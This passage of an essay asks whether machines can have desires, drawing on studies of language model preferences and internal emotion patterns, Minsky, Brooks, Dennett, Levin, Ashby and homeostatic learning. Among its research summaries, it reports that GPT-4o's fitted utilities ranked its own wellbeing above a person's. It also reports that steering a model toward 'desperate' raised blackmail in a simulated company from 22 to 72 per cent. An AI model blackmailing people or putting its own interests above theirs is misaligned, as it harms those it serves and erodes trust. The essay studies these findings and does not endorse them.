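The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. No developer would have chosen some of the preferences. In the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, its own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The result counts against the idea that the answers are random, but it doesn't show that the models want anything, since a price list also ranks items without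 cycles.

The preferences also depend on what the model is doing when someone asks. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, asking the same questions either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Broad rankings of different kinds of outcome mostly stayed the same across these settings. Exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a factor of 2.47 at the median. A model that used a ratio of ten to one in one setting might use about four to one, or 25 to one, in another. Rewording the question had far less effect.

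This doesn't prove that the models have no desires, since an actor's own desires stay the same whatever part he plays. But we would need to find something similarly stable in the model, and the obvious place to look is in its choices about itself. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving outcomes such as shutdown, deletion, loss of computing power and free time. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. We would expect more coherent preferences from a system that cared about its own continuation.

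In all these tests, models choose between outcomes that never happen. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues instead made 20 models do the tasks they picked. In one experiment, a model could do a certain number of items or twice as many. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers had created by working backwards from what models write when they can write anything. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models moved around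 a virtual environment. Their choices generally matched their stated preferences, though small changes to a second test altered their answers.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, because training often rewards models for doing tedious work. This is a puzzle, but learning to predict text may explain more than they allow. People often complain about dull work in writing, and a model that has learned to continue their text could easily have learned to choose as they would. An even simpler possible explanation for the preference for leisure is that a model that produces likely text may tend to pick the question whose answer it was already likely to write.

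A system that desires an outcome should also try to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first worked out which outcomes each model ranked high and low, then asked it to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who did not know about the sponsor compared the entries. Entries written for high-ranked outcomes beat those written for low-ranked ones 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

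The models were capable of doing better, since their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when the prompt simply urged them to make an effort. They also did not simply ignore the sponsor's offer, even if they had no reason to believe in the sponsor. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, their work got worse and won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work with no cause attached. Developers had probably trained the models to oppose these harmful causes. Preferences that nobody had trained into the models on purpose affected which of two options a model chose, but not how well it worked.

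### Emotion-like patterns inside the network

Researchers can also look for wanting in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each word. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all of them. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, such as "blissful" or "hostile". The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "terrified" pattern was stronger for a dangerous dose than for a safe one.

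They then had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" pattern more strongly (a correlation of 0.71) and the "hostile" pattern less strongly (−0.74). To test whether the patterns affected the choices, the researchers artificially added them while the model read about some of the activities, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, enough for the model to choose an activity 77 per cent of the time over one that had previously been an even match. Adding "hostile" lowered the scores by 303 points.

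So these patterns help to produce the model's preferences. It is much less clear whether they are the model's own emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it feels anything. They found the same patterns active whether the emotion belonged to the user, a character in a story or the assistant. The patterns also tended to track whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no lasting mood in the network's activity. The researchers suggest that the model learned the patterns to predict what people would write, and that later training led it to use them when playing the part of an assistant.

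The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the emotion patterns in Claude are knowledge of emotion concepts rather than emotion. They accept that the patterns affect behaviour. In a simulated company, strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent. But fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what the person is motivated to do, and these effects last for a while. They see none of this in Claude, since each pass through the network has the same fixed structure. That conclusion seems premature. A network with a fixed structure can still give more weight to some earlier words than to others, depending on what it is processing, and researchers could measure whether an emotion pattern narrows the range of words it draws on.

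Other work suggests that networks have a general mechanism for ranking options, which can serve different characters or arbitrary goals. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in two models' activations that predicts which tasks they will choose. The direction's response to tasks can reverse when the model plays an evil character. *The Value Axis* (2026) used DPO to train 50 models to pick a certain word from a list. Using the word then raised an internal measure of value that is also tied to the model's confidence in its work. Training alone can therefore lead a network to represent something as valuable and choose accordingly.

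*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing for desire. Valence is the goodness or badness of a state. Berg and Kaiser had models write about visits to two meaningless places, with names like Zone K7 and Zone M2. They then had each model process its finished text again, adding a positive or negative pattern only during the passages about one of the zones. Finally, they stopped adding the pattern and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The text was identical in every condition, and only the model's cache, where it stores intermediate results from the text so far, differed. In five of the seven models, a positive pattern reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone, a negative one made it less likely, and stronger patterns had larger effects.

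This contradicts Heylighen's claim that an upset leaves no trace except in the text, although the cache is normally temporary too. It also gives some support to the idea that models have states that move them towards or away from things. Berg and Kaiser followed training stage by stage in only one family of models, where the effect was nearly absent after next-word prediction and appeared mainly during DPO.

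A desire also has to represent the outcome as good for the one who has it, and the evidence suggests that the models' representations did not. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The patterns also changed the models' predictions about which zone a third person would choose, even if that person had never been to either. The models seem to have stored that a zone was good or bad for anyone, rather than how things had gone for the models themselves.

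In a final experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model tools to steer itself. The model did not tend to give itself the positive pattern, but it regularly removed a negative pattern that the researchers had imposed. It did so more often when the pattern was stronger, and significantly more often than it removed random patterns. This looks more like aversion than anything in the studies of stated preferences. However, an animal that escapes something painful is usually protecting its body, and the negative pattern did not threaten the model's continued existence.

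## Networks of many simple agents

A designer can also give many small processes a simple job each and let their interactions produce the behaviour of the whole machine, instead of writing a goal for the machine or training it on one. Emergence is organised behaviour of the whole that nobody designed any single part to produce. It appeals to people who want a machine with a purpose of its own, because nobody would have specified a purpose that emerged.

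Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In its *Prologue* he proposes to build a mind from many little parts, "each mindless by itself". He calls the parts agents, though most of them are more like a small routine in a program than a person. In the section *Exploitation*, for example, an agent called Thirst stores the fact that water is found in cups but cannot recognise a cup or reach for one. Thirst makes the agent See produce an image of a cup and switches on Find, which looks for the object in that image and can then switch on Get. No agent needs information about how the others work. The arrangement fails if See switches to another object at the wrong moment, because Get then picks up that object instead.

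### Agents that compete for control

In *Cross-Exclusion*, Minsky imagines an animal that is both very hungry and very thirsty. Each need has its own agent, and the agent for the most urgent need always takes control. Hunger is slightly more urgent at first, so the animal treks to the North Plain for food. After one bite, thirst is more urgent, so it sets out on the long journey to South Lake, where a single sip makes hunger more urgent again. The animal keeps going back and forth, getting hungrier and thirstier.

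In Minsky's solution, each agent sends signals that weaken the others. Suppose hunger starts at 10 and thirst at 9, and in each round both agents lose half of the other's current strength. After one round hunger is at 5.5 and thirst at 4. After two rounds they are at 3.5 and 1.25, and in the third round thirst falls to zero. As an agent gets weaker, it weakens the other less, so even a small lead grows until the other agent's strength reaches zero. The animal can now finish its meal, because a bite of food no longer makes thirst stronger than hunger.

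In Simon's theory, a hierarchy of routines controlled the system, and a queue and interrupts handled competing needs. Minsky's agents have superiors too, but the superiors also compete. In *Conflict*, a child's Builder tries to make a tower taller while Wrecker tries to smash it. If the dispute goes on, it weakens Play-with-Blocks, the agent above them both, and then Play, the agent above that. Eventually Eat or Sleep may take over, and the child may go off for a snack without any part of the mind having decided that it was time for one.

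This is a good answer to the complaint that programs are single-minded, but it doesn't explain where the needs come from. In *Mental Proto-Specialists*, Minsky suggests that anyone building an artificial animal should first list everything they want it to do, then ask engineers to find a way to meet each need. The animal's "needs" would be things its builder wanted. Like the drives in Simon's scheme, they don't have to be connected to what keeps the animal running.

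### Robots without a central plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built machines on a similar principle. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) describes layers of simple modules that run at the same time and exchange small amounts of information. A higher layer can suppress the output of a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running. A cleaning robot of this kind might have a bottom layer that turns away from obstacles, a second that wanders, and a third that steers towards dirt. When the third layer detects dirt, it replaces the wandering commands with its own. If that layer breaks, the robot goes back to wandering and still avoids obstacles.

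Somebody watching would say that the robot was trying to clean the floor, but it was deliberately built without any statement of that goal. A historical survey, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks as rejecting explicit representations of goals within the machine, though he allowed partial models of the world. But an engineer still chose the layers and decided which could suppress which, so the robot's purpose is just as derived as it would be if it were written into the machine.

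The approach also had practical limits. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers could not easily change one layer without redesigning the rest. There is no record of Herbert, a robot for collecting drinks cans, completing its whole task without a mistake.

Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, admitted that such systems did not seem as alive as he had hoped. He suggested that the cause might be a few wrong settings, too little complexity, too little computing power, or the lack of something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. He illustrated the last possibility with a simulation of bouncing objects whose programmers had left out mass. The objects would seem to fall correctly, and the error would show only when they collided.

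Brooks thought that computer vision might be missing a principle of this sort, because the systems of 2001 were poor at recognising objects and facial expressions. Much larger neural networks now do both well, which suggests that the earlier systems mostly lacked computing power, data and complexity. But this is evidence about intelligence rather than purpose.

### Hillis's warning and his proposal

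Daniel Hillis, who designed a computer with 65,536 processors, had high hopes for emergence but thought people were using the word to avoid hard questions. He wrote in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988) that it would be very convenient if intelligence emerged from randomly connected neurons as snowflakes emerge from water molecules. We could then build a mind without understanding one. But the concept of emergence doesn't tell a builder how to construct such a system or why it would work.

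A builder must at least know which features of the parts to copy. Hillis describes a simulation of a fluid in which every particle has the same mass and speed and moves along a hexagonal grid, colliding like a billiard ball. Real molecules don't behave this way, yet the simulation produces realistic whirlpools because the collisions conserve energy and the number of particles. The physicists who designed it knew enough about fluids to keep those features and ignore most of the others, but nobody knew which features to keep in a simulation of a mind.

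Hillis tried to estimate how much memory an intelligent machine would need. Experiments suggested that people can memorise less than 100 bits a second, so a 20-year-old who had learned at that rate for 16 hours a day and forgotten nothing would know less than 50 billion bits. His own estimate was a billion bits, give or take a factor of 100.

He also denied that we have to choose between emergence and symbolic thought. In his parable, a race of apes habitually imitates sounds. Catchy sequences, or "songs", spread from ape to ape and compete to be sung. At first they are parasites. Then some songs come to fit particular moods and activities, so an ape that pays attention can tell from a song that another has found food. Apes that remember and understand songs better have an advantage, and the songs develop into the symbolic part of human thought.

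An artificial emergent system would take the place of the apes. Hillis guessed that it would be a "metabolic substrate on which intelligence might grow" once people had taught it what they knew, and that it would not be intelligent by itself. A large language model partly fits this description, since it is a network of simple units trained on a great deal of human writing. But the apes in the story benefit from listening because they need to eat. Hillis requires the artificial substrate to have only the properties that support thought, and he doesn't say whether these include anything like hunger.

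### Ants that never eat

The main objection to all these proposals is that coordination among parts can explain organised behaviour without showing that anything matters to the parts or to the whole. Suppose a program moves 100 simulated ants around a grid. An ant that finds food carries it to the nest, leaving a scent that slowly fades, and other ants tend to follow the strongest scent. Two routes lead to a heap of food, one 10 squares long and the other 20. An ant on the short route makes two round trips in the time that an ant on the long route makes one, so it leaves twice as much scent on each square. More ants then take the short route and strengthen its scent. Soon nearly the whole colony is using the short route, though no ant has compared the two routes.

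The food in this simulation is a number that goes down at the heap and up at the nest, and none of the ants eats it. If the programmer renamed it "litter", the ants would make the same moves, and we would say the colony was tidying up. If the heap ran out, the ants would wander indefinitely, unharmed. We could still predict the colony quite well by treating it as wanting food, so it would pass Dennett's test for having goals.

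Real ants can find short routes in much the same way as simulated ones, but a real colony starves if it brings nothing home. Coordination therefore doesn't explain the difference between them, and the same objection applies to brains if neurons are merely switches. Dennett (2013), in *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, observes that most people think there is nothing it is like to be a termite colony. Yet a brain contains about 100 billion semi-independent neurons, each dumber than a termite. Anyone who thinks the brain has purposes but the simulated colony doesn't has to explain what else the brain has.

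### Neurons with needs of their own

One proposed difference between brains and computers is that the brain's parts are alive. In the 1970s Dennett had explained the mind as a committee of functionaries, each made up of simpler ones, down to parts that a machine could replace. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) keeps most of this picture but regrets having made the committee so orderly. In a computer, every circuit gets plenty of power, and a scheduler hands out processing time in a queue. He had come to believe that neurons compete for the energy and raw materials they need, and that the winners are those that become influential in the brain's networks. He suggests that people feel a computer could never care about anything because its internal economy contains no risks, so it doesn't have to care. He saw no reason why silicon itself should prevent a computer from caring.

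In *Nano-intentionality*, Fitch makes a related proposal about cells in general. A living cell can rearrange its own structure in response to damage or to the distribution of nutrients, and Fitch argues that minds are built on this basic goal-directedness. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2008) discusses a hypothetical computer simulation of an amoeba's parts, perhaps even its molecules. The simulation might respond as flexibly as the amoeba. Fitch could reply that the simulated nutrients feed nothing, like the food in the ant program, but flexibility alone would no longer distinguish the living cell from the simulation.

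It is also unclear how far neurons compete. Conscious Entities rejects Dennett's more speculative idea that human neurons have reactivated the selfish behaviour of their free-swimming ancestors, and doubts that a struggle among neurons would produce well-structured speech. Neurons also rely on neighbouring glial cells for much of their supply, which makes them less like independent traders in a market.

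Even if neurons have needs, we can't assume that a person's purposes come from those needs. Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, accept that neurons are far more complicated than switches. For instance, neurons can signal to particular neighbours and also release chemicals that influence whole circuits. But if we describe neurons as agents, we should do so in terms of what matters to neurons, and that may have no place in explaining how a person remembers something.

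Whether a system has needs can't be inferred from whether its parts do. Everyone in a stadium crowd needs food and water, but the wave they send round the stands needs neither. Conversely, a cell needs nutrients although its molecules need nothing, and Dennett agrees that the simplest moving parts inside neurons have no motives.

Dennett's comparison still suggests that engineers could make each module in a program earn credits by being useful and spend them on processing time, and delete any module that ran out. Failure would then have a consequence inside the system. But the programmer could equally well delete modules at random, or restore the bankrupt ones from a backup, so it isn't obvious that the modules would have anything at stake.

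### Levin's spectrum

The biologist Michael Levin thinks it is a mistake to look for a line between things with goals and things without them. *How to understand cells, tissues and organisms as agents with agendas* (Levin and Dennett, 2020) argues for describing living cells as agents, and Levin's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* extends the approach to engineered systems. He arranges clocks, thermostats, dogs and people along a "spectrum of persuadability". To change what they do, we rewire a clock, reset a thermostat's goal, train a dog or reason with a person. In his view, saying that a system has a goal means proposing a way of dealing with it, and experiments show how well that works.

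As evidence, Levin cites findings that small networks of interacting chemicals can learn, and he says that even simple algorithms have unexpected abilities and go on "side-quests". The essay gives no measurements and doesn't describe a side-quest, but a simple sorting program shows what one might look like. The program goes through a row of playing cards repeatedly, swapping neighbours whenever the left card has the higher number, until no swaps remain. Given the five of clubs, the three of hearts and the three of spades, in that order, it moves the five to the end and leaves the hearts ahead of the spades. It always keeps cards of equal number in their original order, though it has no instruction to do so.

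We can test whether keeping the suits in order is a goal by interfering while the program sorts the cards. If we swap the three of spades with the five halfway through, the program will put the numbers back in order. If we swap the two threes, it will leave them swapped. Sorting by number therefore looks slightly like a goal, because the program corrects for disturbances, while keeping the suits in order is only a side effect. An unexpected ability is not enough to show that an algorithm is pursuing anything.

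Levin has a better argument against critics who say that a machine cannot have a mind because it only follows an algorithm. He points out that human brains follow the laws of chemistry, and we don't conclude that people have no minds. He also argues that an embryo develops so gradually that we can't name the stage at which its chemistry becomes purposeful. This is true, but it doesn't mean that everything has a little purpose, just as the fact that men go bald gradually doesn't mean that a man with a full head of hair is slightly bald.

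Levin says that some molecular biologists regard his views as an extreme form of animism. A more serious difficulty is that his approach, like the intentional stance, leaves open whether a goal belongs to the system or to the people describing it. He says that descriptions of a system are as much about us and our intentions as about the system. On this view, the simulated ants would be gathering food or clearing litter, depending on which description helped us work with them.

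Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, draws the kind of line between living things and digital computers that Levin rejects. Kiefer argues that desire requires activity that a system generates from within. A digital computer treats a range of tiny physical states as the same 0 or 1, and larger fluctuations would ruin the computation. On this view, living things use such fluctuations, so their physical activity and their thinking cannot be separated. Kiefer cites Levin's work to support this view of living things, but denies that digital simulations have desires.

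He compares life to a fire, which keeps itself going once someone has lit it. The comparison clarifies what he means by activity from within, but it also shows that such activity can't be enough for desire, because a fire given more air burns faster and does nothing to save fuel for later.

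## Machines that regulate internal needs

An animal, unlike a fire, keeps its temperature, blood sugar and much else within the limits it can survive. Physiologists call this homeostasis. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a mechanism could find its own way to stay within such limits.

Ashby first needed a definition of survival that he could apply to a machine. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he notes that death destroys neither matter nor energy, and proposes that an animal stays alive while certain variables stay within limits. He called these variables essential. Systolic blood pressure is one, because a man whose pressure drops from 120 to 30 will soon die, while hair length is not, because cutting his hair from four inches to one does him no harm. Essential variables are closely linked, so if a rat's pulse falls to zero, its breathing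 soon stops, its body cools to room temperature and bacteria multiply in its tissues. To find a species' essential variables, Ashby proposed changing different variables and observing whether the animal soon returns to normal or drifts further and further until it has become something very different.

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three a current proportional to how far its own magnet had swung from the centre, and the currents it received pushed its magnet. The direction and strength of these connections determined whether the magnets settled. With some settings they came to rest in the middle and returned there after a push, while with others every movement caused a larger one and the magnets swung away faster and faster.

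Ashby then let the machine change its own settings. Each unit had a switch with 25 positions, and each position gave the connections different values, which he took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch began stepping through its positions until the magnet came back. The machine had no advance information about which settings were good.

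In one test with a single unit, Ashby reversed the connection, so that the current that had been pushing the magnet back now pushed it away. The switch moved once and happened to land on a value that made the unit stable again. When he reversed the connection again, the next three positions failed and the fourth worked.

Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connected the ailerons, which control an aeroplane's roll, the wrong way round, an ordinary autopilot would respond to a small roll by increasing it, and would keep increasing it. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll reached its limit, it would try other settings at random until one levelled the plane. A correctly connected ordinary autopilot might still be preferable, because a random search can take a long time. If only one setting in 10,000 were stable, the homeostat would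 need about 10,000 tries on average.

Ashby set the limits and left the homeostat to find settings that kept the magnets within them, which gives it more freedom than the cleaning robot has with its fixed docking routine. But the magnets' positions are not essential variables by his own test. A magnet that stays at 60 degrees does not harm the homeostat, which could still bring it back to the centre a year later. Ashby treated 45 degrees as the limit of survival because he had built the relay to close at that angle.

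### Neurons that keep within bounds

*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that steered towards lights. Whenever the activity of an artificial neuron in a robot's controller went outside set bounds, that neuron's connections began to change. Di Paolo used artificial evolution, which breeds from the best performers in each generation, to produce robots that could approach one light after another while keeping their neurons within bounds.

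He then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, and they could no longer reach the lights. In most cases the neurons also went out of bounds, so their connections started to change. After steering badly for a long time, the robots were finding lights again. They also eventually adapted to drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, trace the set-up to a 1962 report of a person who adapted to glasses that distorted their vision.

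The lights did nothing for the robots, but regaining stable neurons still brought back light-seeking, probably because Di Paolo had selected for both at once. The neurons of the surviving robots tended to be within bounds when the robots were finding lights. If he had selected robots that fled from lights, they would presumably have recovered their fleeing instead. If a robot's neurons happened to stay within bounds after the swap, nothing would have made it change, however badly it steered.

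### Reward as a fall in drive

The homeostat starts to change only after something has gone wrong. An animal learns where the food is and eats before it is starving. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this by combining homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Each internal variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a current value *h* and a set point *h*\*, the value at which it should be. The drive is the overall distance from the set points:

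D = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

where *m* and *n* are numbers that determine how steeply the drive rises as the variables get further from their set points. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose a robot regulates only its charge, the set point is 100, and *m* and *n* are both 1, so that the drive is the distance from 100. If the robot is at 60, adding 20 units of charge reduces its drive from 40 to 20, which gives a reward of 20. If it is at 90, the same 20 units take it to 110, which is just as far from the set point, so the reward is 0. At 95, the reward is −10 because overcharging increases the distance from 5 to 15. In CoinRun, by contrast, a coin earned 10 points however many the agent already had.

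Keramati and Gutkin think that animals behave as if *n* were greater than *m* and both greater than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance. Twenty units of charge are then worth 1,200 to a robot with a charge of 60 and 2,000 to a robot with a charge of 40, just as food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. Needs also compete, so if the first robot is overheating, with its temperature 60 units from its set point, the same twenty units are worth only about 317. Keramati and Gutkin give the example that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach. Unlike Simon's drives, which determined when a goal interrupted a routine, these drives also affect what an animal or a robot learns to do.

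Keramati and Gutkin prove that, on this definition, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the variables closest to their set points over time. The proof requires later rewards to count for less than earlier ones. Without that condition, a robot at 60 could let its charge fall to 5 before charging fully and lose no reward overall. In the simple case where drive is the distance from the set point, it would lose 55 and then gain 95, a total of 40, the same as if it had charged at once. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, letting the charge fall first is worth −55 + 0.9 × 95 = 30.5, while charging at once is still worth 40.

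The theory also covers learning to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. When the cue came without an injection on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents that learned from reductions in drive also came to warm up in advance.

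A learner would not survive long if it had to experience every danger before avoiding it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time, without knowing which was better. In a million steps, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Long runs of outward steps are unlikely by chance, and each outward step brings a small punishment that makes the next less likely. This only works for dangers that come on gradually. A cleaning robot can't learn to avoid stairs this way, because it gets no small punishments before it falls.

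Even in animals, how rewarding something is can differ from how well it meets a need. An animal has to judge a meal before digesting it, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that it does so by taste and smell. That would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. It would also explain an experiment in which thirsty animals readily learned to peck a new key for water they could drink, while a second group showed no interest in a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, even though the water would have met the need of either group.

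### Hunger and survival in simulated worlds

The computer game *Creatures* used much the same rule eighteen years before Keramati and Gutkin's paper (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996). Its virtual pets each have about 1,000 artificial neurons and a simulated body chemistry. Each drive, such as hunger, is a chemical whose concentration is stored as a number. Anything that raises a drive also produces a punishment chemical. Anything that lowers a drive reacts with the drive chemical to produce a reward chemical, which strengthens the connections behind the creature's latest action. Without hunger, food has nothing to react with and eating brings no reward, so the creatures learn to eat when hungry but not when full.

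The creatures also turned starch into glucose and glucose into energy, and produced antibodies against simulated bacteria. Before the game went on sale, Grand and colleagues occasionally saw what looked like social life, including chases that seemed to result from unrequited love, though they admitted it was hard to know how much of this was the observer's interpretation. They reported no measurements and wrote that sales figures would be their results. Times Higher Education reported in 1998 that the game had sold 600,000 copies.

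According to a Stanford University page, Grand said in 2000 that he was happy to call the creatures alive because they reproduced and metabolised. The 1996 paper did not go that far, and it gives a good reason to doubt the claim. Grand and colleagues explain that digital organisms don't need systems such as a metabolism, and that they included one because the public would expect it. The creatures would have done at least as well if a programmer had deleted the reaction that uses up glucose.

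Later researchers have tried to derive more of an agent's behaviour from homeostasis. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes several designs by the robot-learning researcher Naoto Yoshida. One regulates a simulated body both directly and through behaviour such as eating and drinking. In another, the agent's objective is to maximise its probability of surviving over many steps. Small risks matter a great deal under that objective because they accumulate. An agent with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each step has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps, and raising the chance per step to 99.9 per cent raises that figure to about 90 per cent. Yoshida, Daikoku, Nagai and Kuniyoshi took the same approach in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis* (2024), in which agents learn to achieve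 homeostasis itself. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the method to long-term eating habits.

An engineer who trains an agent this way doesn't have to list the tasks it should learn, but still has to write the survival probability into the objective. The training program computes that probability just as the CoinRun program computed points for coins.

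### A network that depends on what it classifies

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, complain that earlier "homeostatic" systems, including Di Paolo's robots, regulated arbitrary values that the designer had labelled homeostatic. If a value went out of range, the system still worked as well as before. They wanted a network that would work worse if it regulated itself badly. They compare it to someone who has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer while taking a drink now and then to stay alert.

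The network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and at intervals, for example after every 100 images, it can consume a digit. Consuming a digit from 0 to 4 lowers its learning rate, which sets how much each new example changes its weights, and consuming one from 5 to 9 raises it. Suppose the rate is 0.005 and the network reads the digit as a 7, which would raise the rate to 0.0055. The program trains one copy of the network on the last 100 images at 0.0055 and another at 0.005. If the first copy then classifies those images better, the network consumes the digit.

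Man and colleagues made the task harder by randomly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a zero, for example, might count as a nine and have the effects of a nine. Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did best, slightly ahead of the homeostatic network. When they swapped labels after every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. It had raised its learning rate, which let it unlearn the old labels faster. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

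Man and colleagues argue that accuracy matters to the network because if it misreads a digit, it may also misjudge how the digit will affect it. But in their published algorithm, the learning rate changes according to what the network took the digit to be. If it reads a 2 as a 7, the rate goes up only if the test on recent images favoured a higher rate, just as it would for a real 7. So a misreading does little harm, and the benefit probably comes from testing learning rates. A network that tried slightly higher and lower rates every 100 images, with no digits to consume, might do as well. Man and colleagues compared their network with one whose rate was constant and one whose rate wandered at random, but not with one of this kind. They acknowledge that they did not compare it with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate.

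The design improves on earlier ones in one respect. The learning rate is part of how the network works, so a network that drove its rate to zero would stop learning. But anyone could easily repair the damage by setting the rate back to 0.005.

Later work has taken homeostasis in two directions. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026), which cites Man and colleagues, treats it as a way to make networks work better. The other direction starts from a worry Man and colleagues raise about what robots built to preserve themselves might do. They suggest giving such robots empathy as well as self-interest. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) pursue this by linking the internal states of different agents. For example, half of a partner's drive might count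 towards a robot's own. Opening a door that lets the partner recharge from 40 to 60 would then be worth 10 to the robot, even though its own charge stayed the same.

### Who chose the set point

Critics can object that somebody else chose what all these machines regulate. Ashby chose the magnets, Grand's team chose hunger, and Man and colleagues decided that a 7 would be stimulating. The usual reply is that evolution determined what we regulate. Nobody picks their own healthy temperature, and Keramati and Gutkin treat an animal's set points, along with *m* and *n*, as parameters that evolution can adjust. If our hunger is our own even though we didn't choose it, the same could be true of a drive that an engineer chose for a robot.

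A critic could answer that a robot's purpose can derive from its engineer's, whereas evolution had no purpose from which our hunger could derive. This difference is real, but it seems too weak to settle whether a robot can have purposes of its own. If a laboratory assembled a sheep from chemicals to sell its wool, the sheep's hunger would still be its own.

The reply about evolution does not answer the other half of the objection, that the machines have nothing at stake. Ashby held that an organism's species determines its essential variables and their limits. A vet can't make a body temperature of 50°C safe for a horse, but a programmer can change what is safe for the pets in *Creatures* by changing a number. A real robot is somewhere in between. A lithium battery can suffer permanent damage if it runs too low, whatever threshold the engineer picks, so its charge has a limit that nobody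 chose. If the engineer moved the set point below that limit, the robot would ruin its battery even while regulating its charge perfectly.

A more general theory of regulation doesn't remove this difficulty. Keramati and Gutkin note that we can also treat drive as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an organism in a given state. A state with a probability of a half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has 4.61. According to the free energy principle, organisms keep themselves in their expected states by minimising a related quantity. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, hope to use this principle to design agents that are the source of their own needs and goals. They accept that the same mathematics also describes swinging pendulums and the governor of a steam engine, which merely respond to what happens.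 So they look for systems that choose actions by their expected consequences, such as a simulated bacterium that learned to find its way towards food. This distinction is sensible, but a robot that plans its trips to the dock also chooses actions this way, so the distinction doesn't establish that anything is at stake.

A regulating machine's drive serves a need when its set points keep it out of conditions that would damage it. But a robot with a ruined battery can sit on a shelf until the battery is replaced and then work as before, while the tissues of a dead horse soon begin to decay. Some theorists therefore trace need to precariousness, the condition of a system that runs down unless its own activity keeps it going.

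### Whether a need has to be felt

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who co-wrote the paper on the digit experiment, thinks regulation is only part of the explanation. In his view, an organism that has a mind experiences its closeness to the limits of survival as feelings. Man and colleagues add that what we sense becomes meaningful when it bears on maintaining our own bodies.

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms proposes a more specific function for feeling in *The Hidden Spring* (2021). Reflexes can deal with a familiar problem, but in an unfamiliar situation an animal has to choose what to do. It can't add its needs together, because no amount of food makes up for a lack of air. Solms thinks that hunger and suffocation feel different so that the animal can tell which need is more urgent and whether its latest attempt to meet that need is working.

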